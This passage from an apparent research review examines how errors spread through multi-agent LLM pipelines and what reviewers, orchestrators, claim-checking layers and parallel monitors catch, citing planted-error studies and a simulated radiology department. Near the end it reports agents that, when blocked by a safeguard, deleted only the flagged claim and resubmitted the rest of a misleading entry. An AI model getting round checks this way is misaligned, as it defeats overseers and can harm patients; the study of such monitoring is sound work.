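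The debating workers help show how much the hierarchy itself mattered. With no one above them, they succeeded on 66% of the office tasks, 35% of the web research and 33% of the planning, all slightly better than the orchestrated groups. They did slightly worse in finance and in fixing software. They took about as many turns as the orchestrated groups, so the debate saved little. But checking each other's work apparently let workers recover much of what they lost without an orchestrator.

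### Seventeen times as many errors?

Articles about this study also often say that errors are amplified 17.2 times in groups without a supervisor and 4.4 times in groups with one. Taken literally, the first number is impossible, because a single agent failed on more than half of the tasks and a group can't fail 17 times as often as that.

Kim, Gu and colleagues actually define two measures. The task-level one compares failure rates:

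task-level amplification = failure rate of the group ÷ failure rate of a single agent

They put this at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for groups of agents. Averaging the six rows of the table above gives 1.14 for workers alone and 1.03 for workers with an orchestrator, so removing the orchestrator raised the failure rate from about 56% to 62%.

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure. The researchers estimated it by analysing the text in the agents' execution traces, the records of what the agents did, and describe it as the extra work caused by coordination failures. That description is hard to reconcile with the result. Independent workers don't coordinate, and the paper records no coordination failures among them, yet they have by far the highest score. They also took only 58% more turns than a single agent. It's unclear what the measure captures, but it isn't the number of mistakes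 in finished work.

Amplification also did not predict success in the regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor relates to performance when the others are held constant. It had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its combination with a single agent's success rate had a p-value of 0.022, but was not significant after correcting for testing 19 terms at once. Kim, Gu and colleagues concluded that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between arrangements better than the spread of errors does.

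That conclusion is not very secure either. Each arrangement had one trace-level score, which the researchers applied to all six sets of tasks, so the regression could hardly separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the arrangements. Neither the null result nor the 17.2 figure establishes whether errors spread harmlessly or disastrously.

### The errors an orchestrator caught

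A more useful part of the study sorted mistakes by kind. The percentages give the frequency of each kind.

| Kind of error | Single agent | Workers alone | Workers with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Figures more than 5% off | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Relevant context left out | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Failures of coordination | none | 0% | 1.8% |

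Groups with an orchestrator left out relevant context about a third as often as workers alone and contradicted themselves about half as often. Wrong figures fell by only a fifth. An orchestrator that reads several results side by side can see when two conflict or when one ignores what another found. It has much less evidence of an error when a wrong figure appears in an otherwise sensible paragraph. The orchestrator in the lending example had this difficulty with the figures from different years.

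Debate between workers reduced the same three kinds of error, but it reduced omissions and contradictions less than an orchestrator did. Combining debate with an orchestrator made some problems worse. Coordination failures made up 12.4% of errors, or affected a similar share of attempts, and wrong figures rose to 26.4% as workers passed rounding errors to each other.

Compared with a single agent, factual errors were 22.7% less common across the three arrangements with some form of checking and 4.6% more common among workers alone. This gap is large enough to matter, but much smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4.

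### Stronger agents gain less from company

The study's best-supported finding is that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim, Gu and colleagues explain that a capable agent leaves little room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same. One exception was the office tasks, where single agents scored 63% and debating groups still did slightly better.

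The threshold changes with the models. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones will score above 45% on more tasks. This fits the Anthropic engineer's view that the parts around a model become outdated as the model improves. However, the threshold concerns the choice between one agent and several, and is not evidence that a group of strong agents needs less supervision than a group of weak ones.

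### Removing only the middle

Neither experiment removed the middle level of a deep hierarchy while keeping the number of agents and their plan the same. The TAO test removed a middle level, but this also reduced the number of agents and may have cut off the level above. The centralised groups had only two levels, with the orchestrator at the top, and removing it also removed the division of the task, the repeated rounds and all contact between the workers.

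The groups were also too small to need a middle layer, with at most four agents in the main comparison. Turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a group of ten, compared with 7 for one agent. An orchestrator with that many turns to follow might benefit from managers, but Kim, Gu and colleagues didn't test an orchestrator that had them.

A cleaner test could start with an orchestrator, three managers and twelve workers. The experimenter would save the orchestrator's plan and give it to every version of the system, so that all of them started with the same tasks. In the first version, the managers would review the workers' output as usual. In the second, they would forward it unread, which removes the review but keeps the extra step between the workers and the orchestrator. In the third, the workers would report directly to the orchestrator.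 Comparing the first two versions would measure the effect of the managers' review, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the extra step.

Researchers running such a test would also need to know which items were faulty. Both of Kim's experiments mainly scored the final result, so they can't show the miss rate of the agents they removed, or how many of the faults those agents caught would have been caught later anyway. Researchers could measure both by planting errors in the work beforehand.

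## Planted errors in agent pipelines and where a check stops them

Several research teams have planted errors in agents' work and followed them to the finished product. They change one agent's input or output, for example by replacing a correct revenue figure with a false one, and let the other agents work as usual. Because they know where the error is, they can look for it in every later message and record which agents repeat it, correct it or build on it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Planting them also lets researchers repeat the same fault under different conditions. Some researchers also run each task without the error, so that they don't blame the error for mistakes the agents would have made anyway.

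### One false cost figure

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain of four agents that does much the same work as the team in the lending example. A Researcher copies figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a Writer turns the results into a few hundred words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each agent sees only the text from the agent before it, so the Reviewer can't open the filings.

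In one example, the Researcher reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chains, and the Reviewer approves the analysis as well structured. The Analyst's calculation implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before, so they actually fell by about 4%. The Reviewer can't detect the error from the report alone because its explanation is consistent with the false figure.

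Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. GPT-4o, without access to the filings, flagged 72% of the false figures in the Researcher's text, 60% in the Analyst's, 53% in the Writer's and 51% in the Reviewer's. Detection fell most where the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations.

Part of the decline probably has a more harmless cause. In a later set of runs without any checks, the false figure was still present in 92% of cases after the Analyst's step, but in only 66% after the Writer's and 61% in the final report. A reader can't flag a figure that the Writer has left out. (The figure's effects may remain, though. If the Writer dropped the $71.2 billion and kept the 8.3%, the report would still be wrong.)

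More capable models catch more of the false figures, but they still miss some. Given the Researcher's raw figures, an older Llama model flagged 51% of the false ones and the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 87%. Without access to the filing, a model can only judge whether a figure is plausible. All the models did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because a shift of several percentage points often looks absurd, while a cost that is 13% too high looks normal.

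### One check early, in the middle or at the end

Singh and Pawar describe the error as passing through four states. It starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure when the Analyst calculates with it, becomes narrative when the Writer puts it into prose, and becomes invisible when the Reviewer approves it. They treat this as a Markov process, meaning the chance of getting past the next check depends only on the error's current state.

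They measured those chances by putting a check at each of the three handoffs. Each check was a program that compared figures with reference values and passed any correction to the next agent. The first check missed 24.6% of the false figures, the second 48.3% and the third 89.3%. The paper calls these rates escape probabilities, but each is the miss rate of a single check.

With only one check, the share of false figures reaching the final report would be roughly the check's miss rate multiplied by 60.7%, the share that reaches it with no check. This estimate assumes that the next agent always acts on a correction and that false figures which drop out on their own are as easy to catch as the rest.

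| Position of the only check | Miss rate in the state model | False figures left in the report | Miss rate when nothing was corrected earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 24.6% | 15% | 8.1% |
| After the Analyst | 48.3% | 29% | 26.9% |
| After the Writer | 89.3% | 54% | 35.0% |
| No check | – | 61% | – |

On these estimates, moving the check from the first handoff to the last more than triples the false figures in the report. But the 89.3% is misleading, because all three checks were running when Singh and Pawar measured it. Only 24.6% of the false figures were still in the text when the third check ran. It caught 10.7% of the original total, or more than four in ten of those left.

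The last column of the table avoids this problem. It comes from the first experiment, in which a similar program read each agent's text and nobody had corrected anything beforehand. The early check is still clearly the best, but the late one misses about a third of the false figures instead of nine in ten, and a check after the Reviewer misses about as many (32.9%). This experiment used a different model for the agents and gave the program the Researcher's original text to compare with, so its miss rates are probably lower than a real system's would be.

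Multiplying the three miss rates predicts that 10.6% of the false figures would get past all three checks, but 23.1% did, only 1.5 points fewer than got past the first check alone. The same program ran three times and kept missing the same figures. Removing the middle check would therefore reduce detection very little if the other two are in place, but might double the errors in the report if it is the only check.

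Singh and Pawar's main comparison makes the case for early checks look stronger than it is. With checks at every handoff, 16.2% of the false figures remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when the only check came after the Reviewer. But no agent was left to correct the figures that final check flagged, so it could hardly have done better than no check at all. Much of the gap comes from whether errors could be corrected, rather than from where the check was placed. Even without a correction, a bank's lending director who received the same flags could refuse to sign.

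The three early checks together added just 0.9 seconds or so. Only one of their 266 interventions was against a correct figure, but in about a third of the interventions the next agent removed the false figure without inserting the right one.

### How a doubtful claim becomes a firm one

A true statement can also become misleading as agents pass it on. Suppose a worker writes that the retailer's revenue was "probably $4.1 billion, but the company restated its accounts in March". A summary for the next agent gives the revenue as $4.1 billion. The analysis built on that summary looks as certain as the rest of the report, so the reviewer has no particular reason to check the figure and isn't told that the accounts were restated.

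*LProp* (2026) describes how, when a multi-step agent hands off a result without its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgement as a reliable premise and fail to verify it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that an agent given an ambiguous message may invent the missing details.

Often the doubt never gets into the first message. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews evidence that language models prefer decisive answers to hedged ones. It cites an experiment by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

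Asking every agent for a confidence score doesn't help much, because even an accurate score omits what the alternatives were. The agent that miscalculated the share of Caterpillar's revenue had found two possible denominators, and a reviewer who saw only a confidence of 70% would not have known that the other one gave 17.5%. Passing on the alternatives and their sources would supply that information, but the next agent would have more to read and might not use it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) found that models can struggle to use a message even when it contains everything they need, and that short messages sometimes work as well as a longer exchange of questions and answers.

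Singh and Pawar suggest handing over figures in fixed fields with their citations attached, so that the Writer's prose is not the only record, but they didn't test this. Doing so might make a late check nearly as good as an early one, because the person or agent at the end could still trace each figure to its source.

### Errors at the centre and at the edge

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a planted error through teams of three or four agents, built with six popular toolkits. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about moving to a new data source. An agent counted as having adopted the error if its output repeated or relied on the notice without rejecting it.

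In five of the six systems, every agent adopted the error. In the sixth, a chain, an average of 89% did. Some of these teams included a reviewer or a quality tester, but they didn't stop the spread. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time, and in stars, it jumped to all the workers once the orchestrator adopted it. In meshes, where every agent reads everything, it reached the whole team within three steps.

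In the two star systems, all the agents adopted an error that started with the orchestrator, but only 10% of agents in one system and 16% in the other adopted an error that started with a worker. Workers communicate through the orchestrator, so it can keep one worker's mistake from reaching the rest, but no other agent can stop the orchestrator's mistakes before they reach the workers. Merging a reviewer into the orchestrator leaves those mistakes unchecked.

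Xie and colleagues model the spread like an infection. In each round, an agent that repeats the error has a probability β of passing it to each agent that reads its messages. An agent that reads k such agents then picks up the error with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

β, the chance that an agent picks up a piece of text from one agent it reads, was estimated by following a random codeword through teams of five agents. It was 0.92 in a chain and 0.37 in a mesh. But each agent in the mesh reads four others, so once all four repeat the codeword, the chance of picking it up is 84%. Agents have no reason to doubt a meaningless codeword, so these values measure how readily they copy text and probably overstate how readily they accept a false claim.

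The main result also comes from a severe test, because the researchers put the outdated notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are built to follow. When they instead inserted plain false claims as ordinary messages, the claims rarely reached the finished work in most of the systems. The exception was MetaGPT, which runs its agents in a chain. There, the claims reached the finished work in 5% of general-knowledge tasks, 12% of data-analysis tasks and 47% of multi-step mathematics tasks. A wrong figure in a worker's draft would therefore probably not spread nearly as far as an error in the instructions.

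(Xie and colleagues also conclude that later corrections are costlier, but their measure counts the contaminated rounds before the correction. That number naturally rises the longer one waits, whether or not the correction then works.)

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, also found that exposure matters, measuring correct answers instead of repetition. They ran the same questions with and without a planted error in six arrangements of agents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in material that all the agents received, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. With one model, an error in the shared material cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with feedback.

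When few checks are available, both studies support placing them on the material that the most agents read, such as the orchestrator's instructions or a shared source document. A separate reviewer for each worker would cover more messages but might prevent less damage.

### Checks between the agents and beside them

Xie and colleagues also tested a checking layer that reads every message before the next agent does. It splits the message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns those that the record contradicts, along with the conflicting evidence. If a claim is neither supported nor contradicted, the layer can verify it against outside evidence or pass it on tagged as unverified.

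On MetaGPT, about 21% of finished work contained the plain false claims when there was no layer, averaged over the three kinds of task. When the layer verified every uncertain claim, none did. In the setting that used the fewest tokens, the layer tagged uncertain claims without verifying them. There, 4% of finished work contained the false claims, and each usable result took about a third as many tokens. Keeping a claim marked as uncertain seems to have provided most of the benefit. In AutoGen, a mesh, plain false claims had seldom got through without the layer, so there were few for it to stop.

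Judging claims one at a time also let more of the work continue, since blocking a whole message over one false claim can cause more delay than the claim warrants. AGrail, a rival method that judges whole messages, kept the false claims out of 97% of MetaGPT's results, but only 41% of its runs ended in a usable result without the false claim. With the cheapest setting of the claim-by-claim layer, 92% did.

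Every check described so far makes the next agent wait. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) runs a monitor in parallel with the pipeline. When an agent finishes, its output goes straight to the next agent while the monitor reads a copy. If the monitor is confident that it has found an error, the system restores the state saved before that agent's step. The agent tries again, given its failed answer and the monitor's diagnosis, and the later agents redo their work with the new output.

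A monitor running on a small Llama model raised the average score of workers running on a small Qwen model from 69.9% to 74.4% across four benchmarks. On the one benchmark where Liang and colleagues report times, the run took 15.0 seconds, compared with 15.6 for a version that had an extra analysis step instead of the monitor. When Qwen monitored Qwen, the average score was almost the same, but the run took 22.7 seconds. The choice of monitor affected the score more when the workers ran on Llama. Another Llama model raised it by less than half a point, while a Qwen model raised it by 5.5 points.

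This arrangement saves time only if most work is sound. After an error, the original run continues while the corrected one starts, which uses extra compute, and the final step must still wait for the monitors to finish. It suits drafts, which agents can redo, much better than payments or file deletions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes independent errors and that agents that fail together could overwhelm the monitor. They relied on the agents' ordinary mistakes rather than planting errors, and measured only the final scores, so the monitor's miss rate remains unknown.

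### When a longer chain has fewer errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that errors grow as agents pass work along. Chains of two or three agents wrote about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each agent revising the previous answers. The researchers then split each answer into claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them, from 0 (fully supported) to 1. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, but accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

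Between one agent and the next, the chain corrected 35% of the tracked claims, made 19% less wrong, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. Agents deleted another 11%, which lowers the score without adding knowledge, and overcorrected about 4%, spoiling or removing claims that had been right.

But the order of the models explains part of the improvement. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and a Llama model third. Llama's average score matches the third agent's to six decimal places. The improvement could therefore come from Llama making fewer unsupported claims, whatever its place in the chain.

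Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order in a separate test, which helps separate the two explanations. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first. So the chain seems to help, but it lowers the score by about a fifth, rather than by a third as in the main result. Accuracy in those chains was about 79%, almost the same as when GPT-5.3 wrote first, so the loss of accuracy may also have come mostly from changing the model.

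### Predicting how far an error will spread

If builders could predict how far an error would spread, they could choose where to put a check without testing every position. REPA, a model by Yu and colleagues, is meant to predict this spread from measurements of single agents. For each agent, it estimates how errors in the source material and in earlier messages change the agent's input, and how a change in the input changes the agent's output. It then combines these estimates along the routes that messages take.

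With a single kind of error and a simple chain of agents, the share of a change that reaches the end is the product of the shares each agent passes on. If one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on half of what it receives, 40% reaches the end. The full model tracks four kinds of error at once and allows one kind to turn into another, so each agent has a table of numbers instead of a single percentage. If messages take several routes, the model adds the contributions from each route.

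REPA was good at ranking situations by how far an error would spread. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measurements was 0.83 to 0.85 for three models, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A method that predicted the final change directly from the original one scored 0.36 to 0.58. Across ten subject areas, REPA's rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the direct method's 0.25 or 0.26.

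A ranking is enough for deciding which of several agents to check first, but not for guaranteeing that fewer than 5% of errors will get through. In a related test, the researchers disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the changes in the other agents' work. REPA's method found the right agent 77% of the time. Picking the agent whose output had changed most worked only 43% of the time, because the agent with the most visible problem is often passing on another agent's.

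### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the later agents could see. In Singh and Pawar's chain, each agent had only the previous agent's text, and a paragraph about headwinds doesn't contain enough information to work out Boeing's true costs. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all earlier answers, on topics that the models had learned about in training, so later agents could correct a false claim about photosynthesis from their own knowledge. Even in that setup, unsupported claims were much more common for black holes than for photosynthesis.

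The studies also measured different things. Singh and Pawar looked for specific false figures, Xie and colleagues counted agents that repeated a specific notice, and Yu and colleagues measured both correct answers and changes in the text. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, so the average could improve while one serious error remained, and a chain that improved on their measure could still fail on Singh and Pawar's.

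Newer models may also correct more errors, since GPT-5.3 is far more capable than the GPT-4o-mini agents in Singh and Pawar's first experiment. Several of the studies varied the model or the topic within their own set-up, but none repeated another's experiment while changing only the models, the task or the agents' access to sources, so nobody can say how much each contributes to the disagreement. Access looks the most important for review, and it is also the easiest to change. A late reviewer that can open the filings is more likely to catch the false cost figure than an early one that mostly has to guess without them.

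### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Singh and Pawar's program changed numbers without regard to their meaning. Real agents seldom make such mistakes. In the failed financial runs that Guan and colleagues sorted, the problem was usually the evidence. A figure from the wrong year, for instance, still comes from a real filing, so a program that only checks whether the number appears in the source would pass it. The planted errors were also large. Singh and Pawar tested none below 5%, and expect their checks to catch fewer of those.

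Planted errors can also be easier to catch because the figures around an altered one stay correct and may contradict it. An agent that misunderstands a filing is more likely to be wrong consistently. The reviewer might also make the same natural error itself, but it is unlikely to make the same random change to a number. Tests with planted errors will therefore tend to overstate how well a reviewing agent catches natural errors, especially if it shares a model with the workers.

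Tests that use planted errors can be too harsh in some ways. An outdated notice planted in an agent's instructions carries more authority than most real mistakes. Natural errors may also come with signs of doubt that planted ones lack.

*SSCBench* (2026) warns against inferring from the spread of a planted error that agents ignored evidence against it. Researchers must first show that an agent could see the evidence before it first used the false fact. The Analyst and Writer repeated the false cost without ever seeing Boeing's filings, so their repetition doesn't show how carefully they would have treated a contradiction.

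*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) accounts for false alarms by pairing each planted fault with a clean version of the same record. For each of 13 kinds of fault, it subtracts the false alarm rate from the detection rate, so a reviewer that flags every record scores zero. Abstaining counts as a mistake on either version.

Even with such pairs, planted errors measure only how well a reviewer handles the faults someone chose to plant. To estimate what a bank would lose by removing the reviewer, researchers would also need to know how often the bank's agents make each kind of mistake. They could get a better estimate by collecting real mistakes from past reports, inserting them into otherwise correct drafts, and running the pipeline with and without the reviewer.

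## Removing or replacing the reviewer agent

Planted errors can show what a reviewer notices, but noticing an error improves the finished work only if someone then fixes it. Several teams have measured a reviewer's effect on the finished work by running a system with its reviewer, without it, or with a different one. About a third of the tasks failed without the reviewer in one system, while in another the reviewer made no difference to any answer.

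### One worker and three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested a worker-reviewer loop on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. The worker solves a problem. The reviewer reads the problem and the solution, without seeing the official answer, and either accepts the solution or rejects it with a written critique. After a rejection, the worker revises once, and that revision is final.

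The worker was always Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which solved 52 of the problems without review. Tanveer gave its 100 solutions to three reviewers: the worker's own model, the mid-sized gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that could solve almost none of the problems itself. All three read identical solutions, so luck in the worker's first attempt can't explain the differences between the reviewers.

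| | Worker's own model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Wrong answers the worker then changed | 32 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong answers the worker put right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct solutions rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answers the worker then spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers at the end (52 without review) | 58 | 64 | 52 |
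| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

The worker's own model had by far the lowest miss rate as a reviewer, at 15% compared with 44% for gpt-oss-20b. Yet gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy by 12 points, compared with 6 for the worker's own model, and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. The 12-point gain is too large to attribute to chance, but the 6-point gain and the difference between the two gains could both be due to chance.

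When the model reviewed its own solutions, it rejected most of the wrong ones, even though models tend to share their own errors and might be expected to approve them. It also rejected 35% of the correct ones. This did little harm only because the worker repeated its answer in 15 of those 18 cases. In the other three, it changed a right answer to a wrong one. One of these was a problem whose answer was 17, which the worker changed to 7 after the reviewer raised an irrelevant theorem about circles. If the worker had changed all 18 correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy would have fallen to 43%, well below the result without review. Replacing the worker with one that accepts more of the reviewer's objections could therefore make the same reviewer harmful.

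The paper's title credits the reviewer's capability, but the experiment can't separate capability from other differences between the reviewers. It used one reviewer per capability level, all from different model families, and gpt-oss-20b added nearly twice as many tokens as the worker's own model did. A service limit also cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances, so its true miss rate may be lower than 44%. All the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which would have hidden early mistakes in long ones.

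### A reviewer that changed no answers

As the reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98 of the 100 solutions. It correctly rejected the other two, but the worker repeated its wrong answers. The review used 685 tokens per problem, slightly more than solving the problem did. Removing this reviewer would cut token use by about half without changing any final answer.

This would not be obvious from the reviewer's log. The reviewer never raised a false alarm, and its approvals were fluent. In one, it said each step of a solution was correct and endorsed the final answer of 6, when the right answer was 133. Tanveer found that such approvals often restated the worker's argument in polished language without checking it.

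The result holds for one prompt, which Tanveer had shortened to stay within the service limit. With the original, longer prompt, the same model returned mostly empty text, which the loop also treats as acceptance. A weak model may still be useful for reviewing a stronger worker on other tasks. Olympiad solutions are hard to check without being able to solve the problem, but comparing the years in two filings is much easier.

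### Finding an error and fixing it

In Tanveer's loop, a wrong answer becomes right only if the reviewer rejects it, the worker changes it and the new answer is correct. Other studies have examined which of these steps fail.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tested five models, all from 2025 or earlier, on mathematics and science questions. The models either debated in groups of three or reviewed their own answers. In all 14 combinations of model, test and method that the researchers analysed, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers ended up wrong. In Tanveer's experiment, 74% of the answers that changed after self-review ended up wrong, compared with 50% after review by gpt-oss-20b.

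In this study, Nilayam and colleagues count an error as detected whenever an agent's answer differs from the one it received. This definition excludes cases where an agent notices a problem but keeps the answer, and includes cases where it changes the answer at random.

A high share of wrong revisions also doesn't mean that revising does harm, because replacing one wrong answer with another wastes a round but leaves accuracy unchanged. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition mathematics, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 37% to 45%. Accuracy falls only when agents change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Nilayam and colleagues report that under 2% of all changes were made to correct answers, but this can't be true of every test. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, about a third of the changed answers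 became right and accuracy still fell by two points, so it must have changed many correct answers to wrong ones.

A worker can also ignore a correct objection. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements on 4,181 olympiad problems, using the same model throughout. In one, a pipeline, a planner divided the problem, a worker solved it and a reviewer sent the worker advice. In the other, a discussion group, three agents worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

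The pipeline reviewer's objections were correct 86% of the time, compared with 64% in the discussion group. But a correct objection changed the next answer only 34% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 94% in the group. The group solved 89% of the problems, the pipeline 85%, and a single agent that could also retry after a failed submission 79%. The pipeline solved six percentage points more of the problems than the single agent but used about eight times as many tokens.

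Telling the worker to acknowledge each critique lowered final accuracy to 82.5%. Correct objections changed the answer only 17.5% of the time, apparently because the worker could acknowledge a critique and still keep its answer. Placing the critique directly in the worker's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline. Correct objections still changed the answer less often than in the original pipeline, so uptake alone can't explain the results.

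Ignoring advice also helps when the reviewer is wrong. The pipeline kept a correct answer 92% of the time when the reviewer wrongly objected to it, compared with 71% for the group. A builder should therefore check a reviewer's false alarm rate before giving it the power to block work. But if removing a reviewer changes nothing, the reviewer may have been right and had no way to make the worker act on its objections.

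### Agents that check their own work

If workers checked themselves well enough, a separate reviewer would be unnecessary. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents check their own work on 89 tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. They ran ten models on the tasks, used language models to find when each agent first had a complete solution, and recreated the computer's state at that moment. They then ran the task's official test to see whether the solution was right, and compared that with the result of the agent's own check.

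The agents checked their work more than 99% of the time without being told to. They detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of those. When an agent's check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 52% of the time, compared with 32% for first solutions overall. An orchestrator that relied on workers' checks of their own work would therefore still accept many faulty solutions.

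Stronger models did not detect a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 detected 50% and the small Qwen3.5-9B detected 70%. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors, and they were probably harder to detect. It was much better at repairs, fixing 75% of the errors it detected compared with 24% for the small model. So a better worker may leave a reviewer fewer errors to find, but its own checks are less likely to have detected them.

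Removing self-checking would still be a mistake. Average accuracy rose by 25 points between the first complete solution and the end of the task. The agents' alarms were also fairly reliable, since 93% of them concerned solutions that were wrong. Tanveer's self-reviewer raised far more false alarms, likely in part because it could only read solutions, while the agents in this study could also run programs and see them crash.

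### Systems that lost their reviewer

The largest loss occurred in a system that writes illustrated research reports, described in *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research*. Without its verifier, 14 of 100 tasks failed during planning and 18 during research, so 68 produced a report. Those reports had a citation accuracy of 30%, compared with 88% for the full system.

Removing the verifier changed several things at once, as removing tiers from the medical system did. It took away the verifier's fixed rules as well as its AI judgement. The planning failures came from unreadable output, repetition and incorrect use of tools, and a simple program that checked the format and asked for another attempt might have prevented many of them. The verifier also sends researchers back for more evidence. Without it, searches per task fell from 12.8 to 5.1, so some of the lost citation accuracy may come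 from doing less research. The verifier was useful even though it ran on the same model as the planner and researchers and may have shared their blind spots.

The emotion-recognition system in *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (Rashno and Zulkernine, 2026) lost much less performance. Three agents analyze the images, sound and transcript of a short video, another agent names the speaker's emotions, and a critic can ask for one revision. Without the critic, the system's F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 61.2 to 60.7. Precision (the share of named emotions that were right) fell by three points, but recall (the share of the right emotions that the system named) rose by 1.6 points. The critic had been removing some right emotions as well as wrong ones.

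The two reviewers had very different powers. The verifier in the report system could stop a task at each stage and require more searching. The emotion critic was limited to one revision, which the agent had to write from the same observations as before. A half-point difference on 480 clips could also be due to chance.

The same emotion system's F-score fell three points, to 58.2, when the researchers removed a different check, which tests proposed changes to the agents' prompts. The system writes new instructions after repeated mistakes and, with the check in place, keeps them only if they don't lower the score on 60 other clips with known answers. Without the check, it scored lower than the 59.1 it reached with no new instructions.

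Two other removals fall between these extremes. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) describes agents that write software tests. Removing their reviewer lowered the mutation score (the share of deliberately introduced faults that the tests catch) by about 8%. In *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (2026), removing the review agents raised the number of "false gaps" (reports that something is missing when it isn't) from 3 to 10. In one case the system reported that its library had no sequence for a logic gate, although it had already retrieved one. But the full system's count varied between 3 and 7 when the researchers reran it for several comparisons, so part of the increase may be noise.

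### Rules and an AI checker in a radiology department

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for separating rules from judgement. Six models worked as agents in a simulated radiology department, where their tasks included recording whether a doctor had been told about an urgent finding. Many cases included a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. The paper defines a severe error as a false entry that could immediately affect a patient's care.

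Each agent handled every case under three sets of safeguards. The first had only permissions, which limit what an agent may do, and basic checks of its input. The second added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for instance, that a cited report existed and was current. The third added an AI checker, which compared each entry with the sources before the system saved it.

| Safeguards | Cases with a severe error | Change from the row above (95% interval) |
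|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | – |
| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | −2.8 points (−6.1 to +0.5) |
| Permissions, rules and AI checker | 13.2% | −3.5 points (−6.3 to −0.7) |

Together, the rules and the checker prevented about a third of the severe errors. The checker's effect is clearer than that of the rules, whose interval is consistent with no effect, but the two estimates are too close to say which helped more. The researchers tested the checker only in combination with the rules, so the results can be used to estimate the increase in severe errors from removing the checker, but not from removing the rules while keeping the checker.

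About two-thirds of the blocked actions, 404 of 595, would have caused no error. These unnecessary blocks did not measurably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, because the agents could revise and try again. They would be a much bigger burden in a hospital where a person had to look at each blocked entry. Half of the unnecessary blocks in the rules-only version came from one rule, which rejected any claim about a task's status that the other rules didn't cover. Rewriting that rule would be an easier fix than removing the layer.

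Eminovic and colleagues replaced the small model that checked actions with a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, for two of the agents. The stronger model blocked about half as many actions, but its blocks were no more accurate and it didn't prevent any more of the severe errors. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The remaining errors were often based on convincing-looking documents. Agents usually opened the misleading document whether or not they later made a mistake, and more than half of the false written statements in those cases cited it.

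In 24% of the cases where the safeguards correctly blocked something, a severe error still reached the record. Sometimes the agent deleted only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading entry.

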